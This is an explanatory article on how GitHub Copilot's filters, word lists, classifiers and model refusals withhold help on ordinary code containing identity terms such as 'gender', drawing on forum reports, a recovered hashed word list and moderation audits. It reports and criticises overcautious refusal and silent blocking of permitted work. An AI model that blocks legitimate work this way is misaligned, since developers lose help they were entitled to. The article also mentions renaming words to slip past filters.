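# How identity-term filters in coding assistants block legitimate software work

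## How a coding assistant filters what it reads and writes

A coding assistant is a program that writes and edits software using a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and source code. GitHub Copilot, one of the best known, is made by GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary where many developers store and share their code. Copilot has filters meant to keep hateful, sexual or violent material out of its answers. Some developers report that it stops responding when ordinary code contains words such as "gender" or "sex".

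A developer defining a database table for customers might find that Copilot suggests each next line as they type the columns for name, date of birth and telephone number, then stops when they add a column called "gender". Several people describe something close to this in *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's community forum. The developer who opened it blamed banned words that GitHub had written into the product, and reported the behaviour as a bug because it was "unexpected and undocumented". Another, who works in the fashion industry, objected that age and gender are basic to describing the industry's customers. The thread is good evidence that suggestions disappeared for these people, but the explanation comes from the users themselves.

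The complaint in that thread concerns Copilot's inline suggestions, which appear in the editor while the developer types. A suggestion can finish a line, add a block or change code elsewhere in the file, but it takes effect only if the developer accepts it. Because the developer didn't request a suggestion, a blocked one looks the same as Copilot having nothing to propose.

In chat, the developer asks a question in ordinary language and gets back code or an explanation. The developer usually notices a block, because the question goes unanswered.

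Agents carry out a whole task in many steps. GitHub's cloud agent writes code on a separate branch of a project and opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes for people to review. GitHub's command-line agent edits files and runs commands on the developer's machine, and by default it asks permission first.

### One request, step by step

Ryan Salva describes how Copilot builds a prompt, the text that will go to the model, in *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, an undated guide he wrote as GitHub's vice-president of product. Copilot uses the contents of the current file, related files in the same project, file paths and the address of the repository. If a neighbouring file contains a list of ethnic categories, those words may therefore be included in the prompt for a request about telephone numbers. This could be why the developer who opened the forum thread complained that Copilot shut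 down on most of the files in some projects, though that is an inference.

The prompt then goes to a proxy, an intermediate server that GitHub runs on Microsoft's cloud. The proxy checks it for what Salva calls toxic language, meaning hate speech, sexual content, violence and evidence of self-harm. It also checks whether the prompt relates to software and whether someone is trying to trick the model into revealing how it works. Only a prompt that passes every check reaches the model.

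The model's response returns through the same proxy, which runs five checks on it. Two repeat the tests for toxic language and relevance. The others look for obvious bugs and security holes, for identifiers such as email addresses and passwords, and, if the customer has switched this on, for matches with public code. If a response fails any check, the proxy cuts it short or blocks it entirely. In the customer table example, the model may well have written a good "gender" column that the proxy then discarded.

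The guide doesn't explain how the proxy recognises toxic language, which is the most important detail for identity terms. NYU's *Banned* describes an encoded list of 1,170 words that Copilot used, at least partly, for this purpose in 2021. GitHub has written in its Copilot FAQ that its filters block offensive language in prompts and avoid making suggestions in "sensitive contexts". That phrase could cover a gender column, but it is unclear whether GitHub meant it to.

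The best source on how this works as of 2026 is GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions, which describes the product's uses, limits and safeguards. The basic process has hardly changed. Code from around the cursor and snippets from open tabs go to a model, and its suggestions pass through filters for harmful or offensive content and for insecure code. The card adds one element absent from Salva's account, a "mandated refusal response" in the system prompt (GitHub's standing instructions to the model) for requests that may breach GitHub's content policies.

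GitHub also names seven categories of risk in which it evaluates the product:

- hate and unfairness
- sexual content
- violence
- self-harm
- protected material
- jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules
- code vulnerabilities

The card has no list of terms, no threshold at which a filter acts and no figure for how often the filters block harmless work. Its safety tests are deliberate attempts to draw out bad output. These tests find harm that the filters miss, but they would not reveal a filter that blocks too much. GitHub also measures how often suggestions appear and how often developers accept them. Such a filter would lower both numbers, but if it only blocked suggestions in files about people, the average over all code would barely change.

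Copilot's other features have looser filtering. According to GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot Chat, the product may include content filtering "at times", and the filtering applies "when enabled". GitHub also warns there that summaries of code changes can repeat offensive terms from the code. GitHub's *Application card* for agents mostly covers permissions, firewalls and security scans, and lists built-in protection against hateful or offensive content only for Spark, a tool that builds web applications from a description. A developer can also connect the command-line agent to another company's model, and prompts then go to that company without passing through GitHub. Copilot may therefore handle "gender" normally for one person and stop for another because they are using different parts of the product.

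### Where help can stop

A coding assistant can fail to help because of the prompt filter, the model itself, or the output filter. The prompt filter checks text that the developer or a colleague wrote, before the model produces anything. The output filter checks the model's text, so it can block help even when the prompt contains no identity term. For example, if the developer has typed only "name" and "date_of_birth" and the model continues with "gender", the filter can drop that line.

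A model refusal happens when the language model declines a request, which can result from its training or its instructions. Microsoft offers companies a template for such instructions that tells the model not to generate content that is "hateful, racist, sexist, lewd, or violent". This wording doesn't forbid code for a study of sex discrimination, but a model that applies it clumsily might still decline to write the code.

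Software can sometimes tell these failures apart. In Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, a blocked prompt returns an error, while a filtered answer comes with a code showing that the content filter ended it. When an inline suggestion never appears, there is no error or code to show why.

Even a refusal message may not help much. Visual Studio Magazine's *Visual Studio Dev Vexed by Copilot's Obtuse 'Responsible AI' Refusal* (2024) describes a developer who asked Copilot for the difference between TestInitialize and ClassInitialize, two markers for code that prepares a software test. Copilot replied that it had redacted the response "to meet Responsible AI policies". The question contained no identity term. The complaint drew more votes than any other open issue on Microsoft's feedback site for Visual Studio, its programming environment, and ended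 up in a longer thread about the message that appears when a response matches public code.

A separate check, public-code matching, guards against suggestions that reproduce someone else's published code, which may carry licence terms. In June 2022, developers gained the option to block suggestions of 150 characters or more that match public code, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). Salva says the filter removes spaces, compares the suggestion with an index of public code on GitHub, discards any match and moves on to the next candidate. GitHub now says in its documentation that the comparison also includes the surrounding code and that under one percent of suggestions match.

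Those matches come far more often when Copilot has little context, as in a new file. A great many public projects must contain a table of people with a name, a date of birth and a gender, so when a developer defines such a table in a new file, Copilot could withhold a suggestion at the "gender" column for copyright reasons. Because the match rate is under one percent, this is a poor explanation when a developer loses suggestions every time the word appears, but it could explain a single missing suggestion.

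Suggestions can also go missing for more ordinary reasons. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot common problems with GitHub Copilot* lists missing suggestions among the most common problems and points to bad connections and outdated extensions. GitHub adds rate limits and files that an administrator has excluded from Copilot. Exclusion is at least visible, because a diagonal line appears through the Copilot icon.

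To show that an identity term caused a failure, a developer would have to change only that word. They could replace "gender" with "height" in the same table and file, with public-code matches allowed, and try each version several times because the model's output varies. If only the "gender" version kept failing, that would be fairly convincing evidence, but it would not show which filter had acted or whether the model had declined.

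### Which blocks are wrongful

An identity term is a word that names a group of people or a trait that defines one, such as "woman", "gay", "ethnicity" or "sex". A slur is a word usually used to insult a group. Most identity terms are not slurs, but a few words can be either. For example, "queer" is an insult when someone shouts it across a street and an identity term when it is an answer option on a health survey. A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex, race or religion, on which discrimination law forbids basing certain decisions. Code that deals with protected attributes will nearly always contain identity terms, but it need not contain slurs.

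An identity-term filter is any automatic check that withholds help wholly or partly because an identity term is present. The definition covers both a simple word list and a sophisticated model that is more likely to block text containing "transgender".

Whether such a block is a mistake depends on the task. A task is legitimate here if its purpose is lawful and not meant to harm or demean anyone, and if the program would work worse or be harder to understand without the term. If the letters appear by accident, as "sex" does in "Essex", only the purpose matters. GitHub's cards contain no such definition. The closest equivalent is in a different product, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, a workplace assistant. Its users can turn off the filter on harmful content, if their administrator allows it, for work that has to deal with sensitive material, such as content moderation.

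A school register has a legitimate need for identity fields. The school has to know who its pupils are and often has to report on them by sex or ethnicity, and a field called "sex" is more useful for this than one called "field_7". A pay-gap report needs such fields too. One common measure subtracts women's average hourly pay from men's and divides the result by men's, which requires knowing which employees are women. But a program that offers women lower salaries could use the same column, and the words in its schema would be identical to those in the pay-gap report's schema.

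A program that guesses people's sexuality from their names needs its identity terms as much as the pay-gap report does, since it cannot output "gay" without containing the word, but its purpose makes it unacceptable. A name is very poor evidence of sexuality, so many of the guesses will be wrong, and a person labeled gay could lose a job or, in a country that punishes homosexuality, go to prison. However, a researcher might write the same code for an acceptable purpose, such as showing that a commercial product of this kind does not work, and the file may not state that purpose.

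This last case is hard to filter. The program contains no slur or insult, so a check for offensive language could detect little except the identity terms. The check would have to flag those terms to stop the program, and it would then probably block the school register too.

Sorting requests by what they are for and by what the filter does gives four outcomes.

| | Filter blocks the request | Filter lets the request through |
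|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate task** | Wrongful block | Help as intended |
| **Harmful task** | Harm prevented | Missed harm |

Statisticians call a wrongful block a false positive and a missed harm a false negative. The wrongful-block rate is the share of legitimate requests of a given kind that the filter blocks. This rate can't be calculated from a forum thread, because the posts come from people who were blocked, and those who wrote a "gender" column without trouble had little reason to post.

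Even if a filter blocks only a small share of legitimate requests, nearly all of its blocks can be mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers send 100,000 requests containing identity terms and that 100 of them are harmful. A filter that stops 90 of the harmful requests and five percent of the legitimate ones will block 4,995 legitimate requests, so about 98 of every 100 blocks will be mistakes. Nobody outside GitHub can tell how close these numbers are to the real proportions, but harmful requests are probably uncommon among people writing database tables.

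Collateral harm is the loss that wrongful blocks cause to developers and to the people their software serves. It depends on the effect of each block as well as the number of blocks, because many take a developer only a few seconds to type around, while others lead to changes in the software. One commenter in *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects* advised putting "x_" in front of the blocked word or inventing code words for it. A team that takes this advice may get its suggestions back, but the next developer has to decipher the schema. If that developer guesses wrong, the mistake ends up in a pupil's or patient's record.

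## Blocking by word list

Putting "x_" in front of a blocked word helps only if the filter treats "x_gender" as a different word from "gender". Some filters do, and others would block both, depending on how they find words in text. Finding words is harder in code than in ordinary prose.

### How a filter matches words

A word-list filter usually works in four steps:

1. It splits the text into words.
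2. It turns capital letters into small ones, so that "Gender" and "gender" count as the same word.
3. It compares each word with the entries on the list.
4. If it finds a match, it withholds the suggestion.

Nothing in these steps depends on what the code is for, or even on what the word means in it.

Most programming languages don't allow spaces in variable names, so programmers join words with underscores, as in "date_of_birth", or with capitals, as in "dateOfBirth". Many common text-search tools count an underscore as a letter, so a search for the whole word "sex" will miss "passenger_sex". A filter that first splits names at underscores and capitals will find it.

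Substring matching looks for the listed letters anywhere, without first splitting the text into words, so it finds "sex" in "passenger_sex" but also in "Essex". In *Taboo toponymy*, a Language Log post about place names that contain rude words, a linguist calls this method much more dangerous than searching for whole words.

Suppose a list consists of "sex", "man" and "trans", and a ferry company's booking program contains the ten lines below. The company uses "comp_man" for the company manager who approved a booking and "trans_date" for the date of a transaction. All three filters ignore capitalization.

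| Line | Code | Whole words, names left intact | Whole words, names split | Substrings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `name = row["name"]` | passes | passes | passes |
| 2 | `sex = row["sex"]` | **blocked** | **blocked** | **blocked** |
| 3 | `passenger_sex = "F"` | passes | **blocked** | **blocked** |
| 4 | `crewSex = "M"` | passes | **blocked** | **blocked** |
| 5 | `comp_man = "J. Ortiz"` | passes | **blocked** | **blocked** |
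| 6 | `trans_date = "2026-03-01"` | passes | **blocked** | **blocked** |
| 7 | `transaction_id = 4182` | passes | passes | **blocked** |
| 8 | `command = "save"` | passes | passes | **blocked** |
| 9 | `county = "Essex"` | passes | passes | **blocked** |
| 10 | `total = price * quantity` | passes | passes | passes |

None of these lines is harmful, so every block in the table is a mistake. Substring matching blocks eight lines, three of them only because "transaction", "command" and "Essex" contain listed words. Splitting names and comparing whole words avoids those three mistakes but still blocks "comp_man" and "trans_date", because the abbreviations "man" and "trans" are also words on the list. Comparing whole names without splitting them blocks only line 2, but anyone can easily evade that filter by adding an underscore and another word to a listed word.

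Line 2 fails under every rule because it contains the word "sex" and uses it to mean sex. Better matching can't fix this. The filter's owner would have to take the word off the list or make the filter consider something besides the word.

Small choices in the first two steps can change the result. If the substring filter did not ignore capitals, it would let "crewSex" through but still block "Essex". If underscores were deleted instead of treated as word breaks, a whole-word filter would read "comp_man" as "compman" and let it pass, but a substring filter would find "sex" in "is_exact". The same problem can occur in names that use only capitals to separate words. In 2014 some British internet providers reportedly blocked a file from the online game League of Legends because its name, "VarusExpirationTimer", contains "sex" when capitals are ignored.

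The amount of text that a filter checks at once also affects how much code it blocks. If Copilot proposes all ten lines as one suggestion, a single match can block the whole suggestion. If the filter checks the prompt, "sex" in line 2 can stop Copilot from helping with every line the developer writes after it, including the total price in line 10.

Google publishes a word list for code, which a project can use to block words when programmers upload changes. The list is mainly meant to replace terms such as "slave" and "blacklist", but it also includes "he" and "she". Each entry needs its own decision about where a word begins and ends. Google matches the pronouns only as whole words; otherwise "he" would also match "the", "cache" and "header". It matches "native" as a substring, which catches "alternative". Another version of the list matches "native" only at the start of a word, and does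 the same for "red line", which would otherwise match "shared_line". Projects can exempt terms that their code still uses too often to block.

### Scunthorpe and the Enola Gay

Substring matching caused problems long before coding assistants existed. When the American internet provider AOL entered the British market in 1996, its sign-up system rejected the name of Scunthorpe, a town in the north of England, because the second to fifth letters spell an obscenity. Customer support told one resident that AOL now spelled the town's name "Sconthorpe", according to Tedium (2016), an online newsletter. A spokeswoman told the local newspaper that AOL was working on a fix. People who write filters still call this mistake the Scunthorpe problem.

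Whole-word matching would have let Scunthorpe through, but it would still have flagged the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima. In early 2025 the US Defense Department was removing material about diversity from its websites, following an order from President Trump. *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge* (Copp, Baldor and Vineys, 2025), an Associated Press report, describes a database of images that the military had marked for removal. The database included photographs of the Enola Gay and of service members with the surname Gay. It also included several photographs of a dredging project in California, apparently because an engineer in one of them had the same surname.

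Another photograph showed army biologists recording data about fish. Its description mentioned the fish's weight, size, hatchery and gender, and the word "gender" seems to have put the photograph on the list. This case is closer to the Copilot complaints than Scunthorpe or the Enola Gay is, because the biologists really were recording gender, just as line 2 of the ferry program really is about sex. "Gender" was on the word list for a reason unrelated to their work.

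Copp and colleagues inferred these causes from the entries, and the Pentagon did not explain how its staff had searched. A word search seems likely because the Marine Corps had one civilian available for the work, who had identified at least 10,000 images by the Corps's estimate. But a search for diversity words doesn't obviously explain why a photograph titled "Deadlift contenders raise the bar pound by pound" was on the list. Most of the marked images showed women and minorities, whom the purge was targeting, so matching errors were a small part of what it removed.

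### Copilot's encoded list

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, discovered Copilot's list of 1,170 encoded words in 2021. The list applied to what developers wrote and what Copilot generated. Besides offensive terms, it contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist", according to NYU. Dolan-Gavitt called the approach "really just a list of bad words" and thought some entries were there to avoid embarrassment.

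GitHub had stored each word as a hash, a number that a fixed calculation produces from the letters. Dolan-Gavitt (2021), in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*, published the code he wrote to recover the words. It is an add-on for John the Ripper, a program that guesses passwords. The calculation starts from the number 352,960,512 and then updates a running total *t* for each character *c* in the word:

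*t* → (33 × *t*) XOR *c*

Here *c* is the character's numerical code, XOR is an operation that compares two numbers bit by bit, and the computer keeps only the last 32 bits of the result. In base 16, this gives 4db3a50e for "sex" and 4db325ee for "Sex". A filter that uses these hashes therefore has to convert text to lowercase first, or it will miss words that begin with a capital.

Dolan-Gavitt's program decodes the list by hashing one guess after another and checking whether each result is on it. Different strings can have the same hash, so a match doesn't prove that a guess is correct. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters but only about 4.3 billion possible hashes, so about 49 of these strings share each hash on average. Someone then has to pick out the real word. Shared hashes would rarely have caused wrongful blocks, though, because the chance that an unlisted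 word has the same hash as one of 1,170 entries is roughly one in 3.7 million.

The hashes also suggest that the 2021 filter compared whole words. Comparing the hash of "Essex" with the hash of "sex" doesn't reveal that one word contains the other, so Copilot would have had to hash all 15 fragments of "Essex" to find the match. That is possible, but it would be an odd design for a filter that runs while people type.

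It is less clear how the filter treated underscores. Dolan-Gavitt tested his code with seven words, including "qrsqrt", which looks like "Q_rsqrt", a well-known function in the Quake III source code, in lowercase and without the underscore. If he took the word from Copilot's list, the filter probably deleted underscores before hashing, and both "x_gender" and "trans_date" would have passed. But he may have made it up as a test, as he presumably did with "thisisalongstring".

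The most important question is whether "gender" and "sex" were on the list, and the published evidence doesn't settle it. Dolan-Gavitt's code contains the method and the test words but not the decoded entries, and NYU names only five entries. Three of those five, "communist", "liberal" and "socialist", describe people by their beliefs and aren't usually slurs. The list therefore went beyond slurs, so it is quite plausible that GitHub also included "gender".

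It is also unknown whether Copilot still uses a word list. GitHub's description of the filters in its 2026 card would fit a list, a classifier or both. Dolan-Gavitt could study the 2021 list because it came with the product. If GitHub now keeps a list on its own servers, people outside the company can't extract it in the same way.

### What developers have reported

Complaints about "gender" go back to Copilot's preview. In *Mining Cultural Structure From Copilot*, a blogger describes asking it for JavaScript web forms to see what assumptions about people it had picked up. Copilot produced forms for ethnicity, race and political beliefs. It also answered some prompts about gender and sex, but others, such as "A field for entering a user's gender", produced nothing. The blogger thought GitHub had probably intervened by hand, "though I can't be sure", and warned that the same prompt sometimes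 gave different results.

The developer who opened the later thread on GitHub's forum complained about the words "sex" and "gender". A commenter in *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects* wrote that the behaviour was "still on today" and seemed unlikely to go away. GitHub does not appear to have replied there.

The complaint spread in early 2025 to Lemmy, a network of independently run discussion forums, under the heading *Copilot purposely stops working on code that contains hardcoded banned words*. According to the rest of the heading, Copilot refuses to help if a developer starts the names of transactional data with "trans_". A filter that splits names at underscores would make this error, as in line 6 of the ferry program, and a lot of accounting software must have such names. But this is the weakest of the reports, because nobody in the discussion describes trying it.

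Someone who works in school technology gave a more specific account in the same discussion. They wrote that, as recently as the previous Friday, Copilot had stopped whenever the code involved gender or ethnicity. It would not write "Gender" where it would write "HomePhone". This is close to a test that changes only one word, although the commenter doesn't mention how many times they tried each word.

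Other users had no trouble. One had used Copilot to analyse census data in the statistics language R, with categories such as "transgender" and "homosexual". After reading the complaints, they wrote more code with the exact name of each minority and again were not blocked. Another asked Copilot for a script to sort contacts by gender, then for a version that showed transgender people in bold, and got both. A third user replied that the failure was in autocomplete, not chat, and posted an example in which autocomplete did not finish a script involving gender.

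The successful chat may not have tested GitHub's filters at all, because the person may well have been using Microsoft's general-purpose chatbot, which is also called Copilot. The same person also asked for advice about a child who might be transgender and received five paragraphs of it. GitHub Copilot checks whether a request relates to software, and this one doesn't. The user who worked with census data doesn't specify which Copilot or which feature they used either.

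*GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?*, an undated blog post by a developer who works in R, comes closest to a controlled experiment. The developer made a small table of five Canadian cities, with each city's population, median age and median income, and the percentages of its people who were immigrants, had been to university, were transgender or worked as data scientists. The developer then asked Copilot to help write seven short functions, each to look up one of these figures.

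Copilot wrote the functions for population, age and income correctly. On the function for immigrants it stopped in three places:

- in the description, where the next word should have been "immigrants"
- in the function's name, after "get_"
- in the command that selects the column

The developer typed the missing words by hand and went on to the function for university education, which Copilot wrote without trouble. Copilot then stopped at the same three places in the function for transgender people. To check whether Copilot was just worse at unusual topics, the developer tried data scientists. Copilot had no difficulty, even though Canada's census asks about immigration but not about whether someone works in data science.

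If two of the seven functions had failed at random, the chance of it being these two would be one in 21. That is suggestive, but the developer had already noticed Copilot stalling before designing the test, and seems to have run it only once. The alternation between failure and success is stronger evidence. A bad connection is unlikely to have failed for immigrants, recovered for universities, failed again for transgender people and recovered again.

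The test also suggests where the block occurred. The names "immigrant_percent" and "transgender_percent" were in the table from the start, so they were very probably in the prompt when Copilot wrote the other five functions. A filter that rejected every prompt with those words would have stopped all seven. Copilot stopped only where the next word should have been the identity term, which suggests that either the output filter removed it or the model avoided it. In another case, Copilot refused to help a Lemmy user with a slur-detection script until the user took the list of slurs out of the file, which suggests a check on the prompt. Copilot may well check both prompts and output, with different rules for each.

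Another comment on Lemmy describes typing "assert", a common command in software tests. When the commenter paused after "ass", Copilot suggested nothing, but a suggestion appeared once they typed the next letter. A substring filter would still have found "ass" in "asse", so the observation fits whole-word matching, unless it was a coincidence or a joke. But the reports about "trans_" and "get_immigrant_percent" make sense only if a filter checks the parts of names with underscores. A filter that splits names and then compares whole words would explain all three reports. It would also block "x_gender", but the person who recommended that trick never claimed to have tried it on Copilot.

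This explanation is consistent, but it relies on reports from three people who tried different words and may have used different versions of Copilot. A classifier, or a model that avoids sensitive subjects, could explain the results for "immigrant" and "transgender" just as well. The reports make it likely that identity terms have at times caused Copilot's inline suggestions to fail, but they don't establish that a word list was responsible. There seems to be no public test of the versions in use in 2026.

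### Why a silent block is hard to trace

A developer may not notice when GitHub's proxy cuts an inline suggestion short, because a suggestion that stops just before "gender" can look as if it ended there on its own. AOL's customers in Scunthorpe, by contrast, knew that the system had rejected their town's name and could ask why.

Developers may not see a refusal by the model either. GitHub requires the model behind inline suggestions to produce only code edits, and doesn't explain what the editor does with the refusal message the model is required to give. If the editor drops everything that isn't a code edit, the developer will see nothing.

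The developer's employer can also be responsible. Some companies send their traffic through their own filter, for example to remove personal information. According to GitHub, if this filter drops a request, Copilot will offer no completion and "may show an error message", but if the filter only alters the request, Copilot can process it as usual. The same line could therefore get different results at different companies, even if GitHub treated them identically.

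Copilot may also offer nothing for ordinary reasons. If, hypothetically, that happened 30 percent of the time, one failure after "gender" would mean very little. Five failures in a row would happen by chance only about once in 400 runs of five attempts, so they would be fairly good evidence that something in the code was responsible.

Finding the word responsible takes longer, and few people would go to this trouble for a line they could type in ten seconds. In a file of 64 lines, a developer could delete half, see whether suggestions return, and keep halving the part that contains the problem. This takes six rounds, or up to 30 attempts at five per round, and it works only if a single line triggers the filter. If "sex" is in the first half of the file and "ethnicity" in the second, deleting either half won't bring suggestions back. The word may also be in another file, because Copilot takes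 snippets from other open tabs.

This also makes it hard to judge how common such blocks are. Developers who don't notice a missing suggestion won't report it, so complaints may reflect only a small part of the problem. But developers who have read that Copilot bans "gender" may mistake a dropped connection for a block and report it.

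## Blocking by classifier and by model refusal

Many filters use a classifier, a trained model that scores text for each kind of harm, and block the text if any score is too high. These filters can block a word that isn't on any list. A classifier takes the surrounding words into account, so it should be able to allow "sex" in a passenger record and block it in a pornographic story. But classifiers can also learn to treat an identity term as a sign of abuse regardless of context.

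### From score to block

OpenAI's moderation service scores text from 0 to 1 in each of several categories, including hate and harassment. A higher score means more confidence that the text breaks OpenAI's rules. Microsoft Q&A's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* points out that the score is not a probability, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the text has an 80 percent chance of breaking the rules.

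The filter blocks any text whose score reaches a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it lets through a text that scores 0.49 and blocks one that scores 0.51. A lower threshold blocks more harmful text, but also more harmless text.

Azure OpenAI's classifiers instead assign text a severity level of safe, low, medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, Microsoft blocks prompts and answers rated medium or high in any category, and it applies the same filters to code as to prose. The table summarizes how Microsoft defines the levels for the two categories that matter most for identity terms.

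| Severity | Hate and fairness | Sexual | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Terms about groups in statistics, medicine or education | Sexual terms in the same settings | Passes |
| Low | Prejudiced opinions; slurs quoted in research | Medical diagnoses; anatomy in fiction | Passes |
| Medium | Insults; descriptions of a group as inferior | Sexual arousal; advertisements for sex toys | **Blocked** |
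| High | Calls for violence against a group | Sexual violence; abuse of children | **Blocked** |

A column called "gender" in a customer table is clearly safe by these definitions, so if Azure's filter blocked it, the classifier would have made a mistake. A word list, by contrast, works as designed when it blocks every line that contains "sex".

Microsoft's definitions do cover some legitimate text, though. Historical references to the Holocaust count as medium-severity violence even if they don't endorse it, so the filter could block help for a developer building a Holocaust museum's catalogue even when the classifier works correctly. The low-severity category includes text that defends or praises an identity group, as well as prejudiced text. The default setting lets this text through, but a customer who chose the "low" threshold would block it. Microsoft's documentation calls that setting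 the "least restrictive", although by its own description the setting blocks the most.

Classifiers can also block prompts that contain no identity terms. Pierre-Yves (2025), in *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, describes building a chatbot that was supposed to ask French users at the start whether they preferred formal or informal address. Azure blocked the instruction and labelled it "Sexual (medium)". The instruction contains nothing sexual, though it includes the phrase "for the first time", which might be common in erotic writing. A Microsoft support staff member replied that the models "err on the side of caution", which can lead to over-blocking, and that they might be more sensitive in French.

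Microsoft trained and tested these classifiers on eight human languages, including French, and warns that accuracy may vary in others. It doesn't mention programming languages, so it is hard to know how well the classifiers work on Python. It is also unclear whether GitHub ever runs Copilot's code through them, because it doesn't name any classifier it uses.

### How an ordinary word becomes a warning sign

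Developers train a classifier on examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. The classifier scores each example, and the training process compares the score with the human label and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, words that appear mostly in harmful examples raise the score. This is the right result for slurs, but an identity term will also raise the score if most of the examples that contain it are insults.

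Google researchers ran into this problem with a classifier for toxic comments, which they trained on the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. According to figures they published in 2018, "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 percent of all comments. Suppose, to keep the numbers round, that one comment in ten was toxic. Then out of 10,000 comments:

- 1,000 would be toxic, and 30 of these would contain "gay"
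- 50 comments in total would contain "gay"
- 30 of those 50, or 60 percent, would be toxic

A classifier that used only the word "gay" would therefore be right more often than not if it labeled comments containing that word toxic. Google's classifier used the other words too, but it still gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score. The other four words are common in every kind of comment, so they do little to lower the score.

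The researchers tried to fix this by changing the training data so that short comments with certain identity terms were no more likely to be toxic than other short comments. A follow-up, *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), tested the result on real comments. The bias had fallen in short comments, where it had been worst, but had changed much less across comments of all lengths. Harmless comments about identity still tended to score too high.

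A line of code is also short, and the only English in it may be an identity term. That could make it as easy to misclassify as "I am a gay man". But people rarely put brackets and equals signs in insults, and a classifier trained on enough code could learn that these symbols usually mean the text is harmless. Whether this happens depends on training data that companies don't publish.

The Wikipedia figures also concern a word for a group of people, whereas most of the complaints about Copilot concern "gender", which names a trait. "Gender" isn't an insult, and there is no obvious reason for it to be six times as common in toxic comments. A classifier could still learn to treat it as suspicious because it comes up in a lot of angry political arguments, but this is a guess. "Sex" is easier to explain because it must be common in the examples used to train classifiers to recognize sexual content.

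### The substitution test

A tester who can see the scores can also find such an association by changing a single word, such as "gender" to "height" in the customer table. The Python line below counts how many survey respondents gave a particular answer. The scores are invented, and the filter blocks anything above 0.5.

| Code | Hate score (invented) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `total = answers.count("gay")` | 0.62 | **Blocked** |
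| `total = answers.count("straight")` | 0.21 | Passes |
| `total = answers.count("married")` | 0.04 | Passes |

All three lines do the same thing, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.04 must come from the word. Testing several words helps because any one of them might be unusual. "Straight", for example, also describes lines and roads, which could lower its score.

If the company raised the threshold to 0.7, all three lines would pass, but the gap between their scores would not change. A slightly longer suggestion with a second identity term might still be blocked. The scores therefore provide more information than the blocks do, but Copilot's users can see only whether a suggestion appears. If Copilot completed the line nine times in ten with "straight" and six times in ten with "gay", a developer would need about 30 attempts with each word for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.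 The R user's comparison of "immigrants" with "data scientists" was an informal version of this test.

Fasching and Lelkes ran substitution tests on a much larger scale in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, comparing seven systems, including OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services and general models such as GPT-4o. Each test sentence combined "all" or "some", the name of a group, a hateful phrase and sometimes a call to exclude or harm the group. The names included neutral terms and slurs. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, the systems agreed more about sentences that mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation than about the same sentences with groups defined by education, interests or class.

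Changing only the group named in a sentence can therefore change the decision. But most of these sentences should have been blocked, so the results are better evidence of missed hate than of wrongful blocks. A test for wrongful blocks needs a sentence that stays harmless whichever word the tester inserts, like the line of Python above.

The method works for model refusals too. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) examined requests for harmful text about different groups and found that models refused more often for some groups than for others. Refusing was again the right answer, so the differences show that the group's name affects refusals, but not that anyone lost legitimate help. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) is better suited to finding wrongful refusals because it compares ordinary questions in which the person mentions no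 identity, is explicitly straight or is explicitly LGBTQIA+. The version without any identity matters because a model might react to every mention of sexuality, which comparing only "gay" with "straight" would miss.

### What recent audits found

Commercial services still have the same problem as the older Wikipedia classifier. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five of these services and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services flagged too much material about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, including replies that argued against hate. They also missed hate expressed in coded language, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. Relying on particular words could explain both errors, because those words appear in some harmless text and are missing from some hateful text. OpenAI's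 and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

Social media posts aren't much like the text that people exchange with an AI system. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, therefore tested one traditional moderation service and four meant for generative AI on both short posts and longer texts of the kind people write with AI. The services were more likely to wrongly flag speech related to nine identity groups than other speech.

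The services were more likely to flag text about disability as self-harm or a health matter, and text about religions other than Christianity as violent or hateful. If coding filters make similar mistakes, a self-harm filter could block a developer's work on disability benefits. A developer who had read only complaints about banned gender words might not think to check that filter.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether eight AI systems could recognize when a writer was using a slur in a reclaimed sense, as a friendly or proud word within the group it usually insults. Four of the systems were built for moderation, and four were general-purpose language models. The test used 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post.

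Chance and Chang measured agreement between each system and the majority of annotators with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of posts on which the system and the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Over all 300 posts, the systems scored from −0.10, which is worse than chance, to 0.30, which is only modestly better.

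One of the moderation systems, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. A word list would do the same, although WildGuard is a language model trained for moderation. About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that called every post derogatory would be right about the other 41 percent, but its kappa would be zero because it would not distinguish between the two kinds of use. WildGuard's developers designed it to judge requests to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers, not free-standing posts.

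Better instructions reduced wrongful blocks by ShieldGemma, a Google system that checks text against a written policy, but mainly by making it more lenient overall. When Chance and Chang told it that reclaimed language doesn't break the rules, its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

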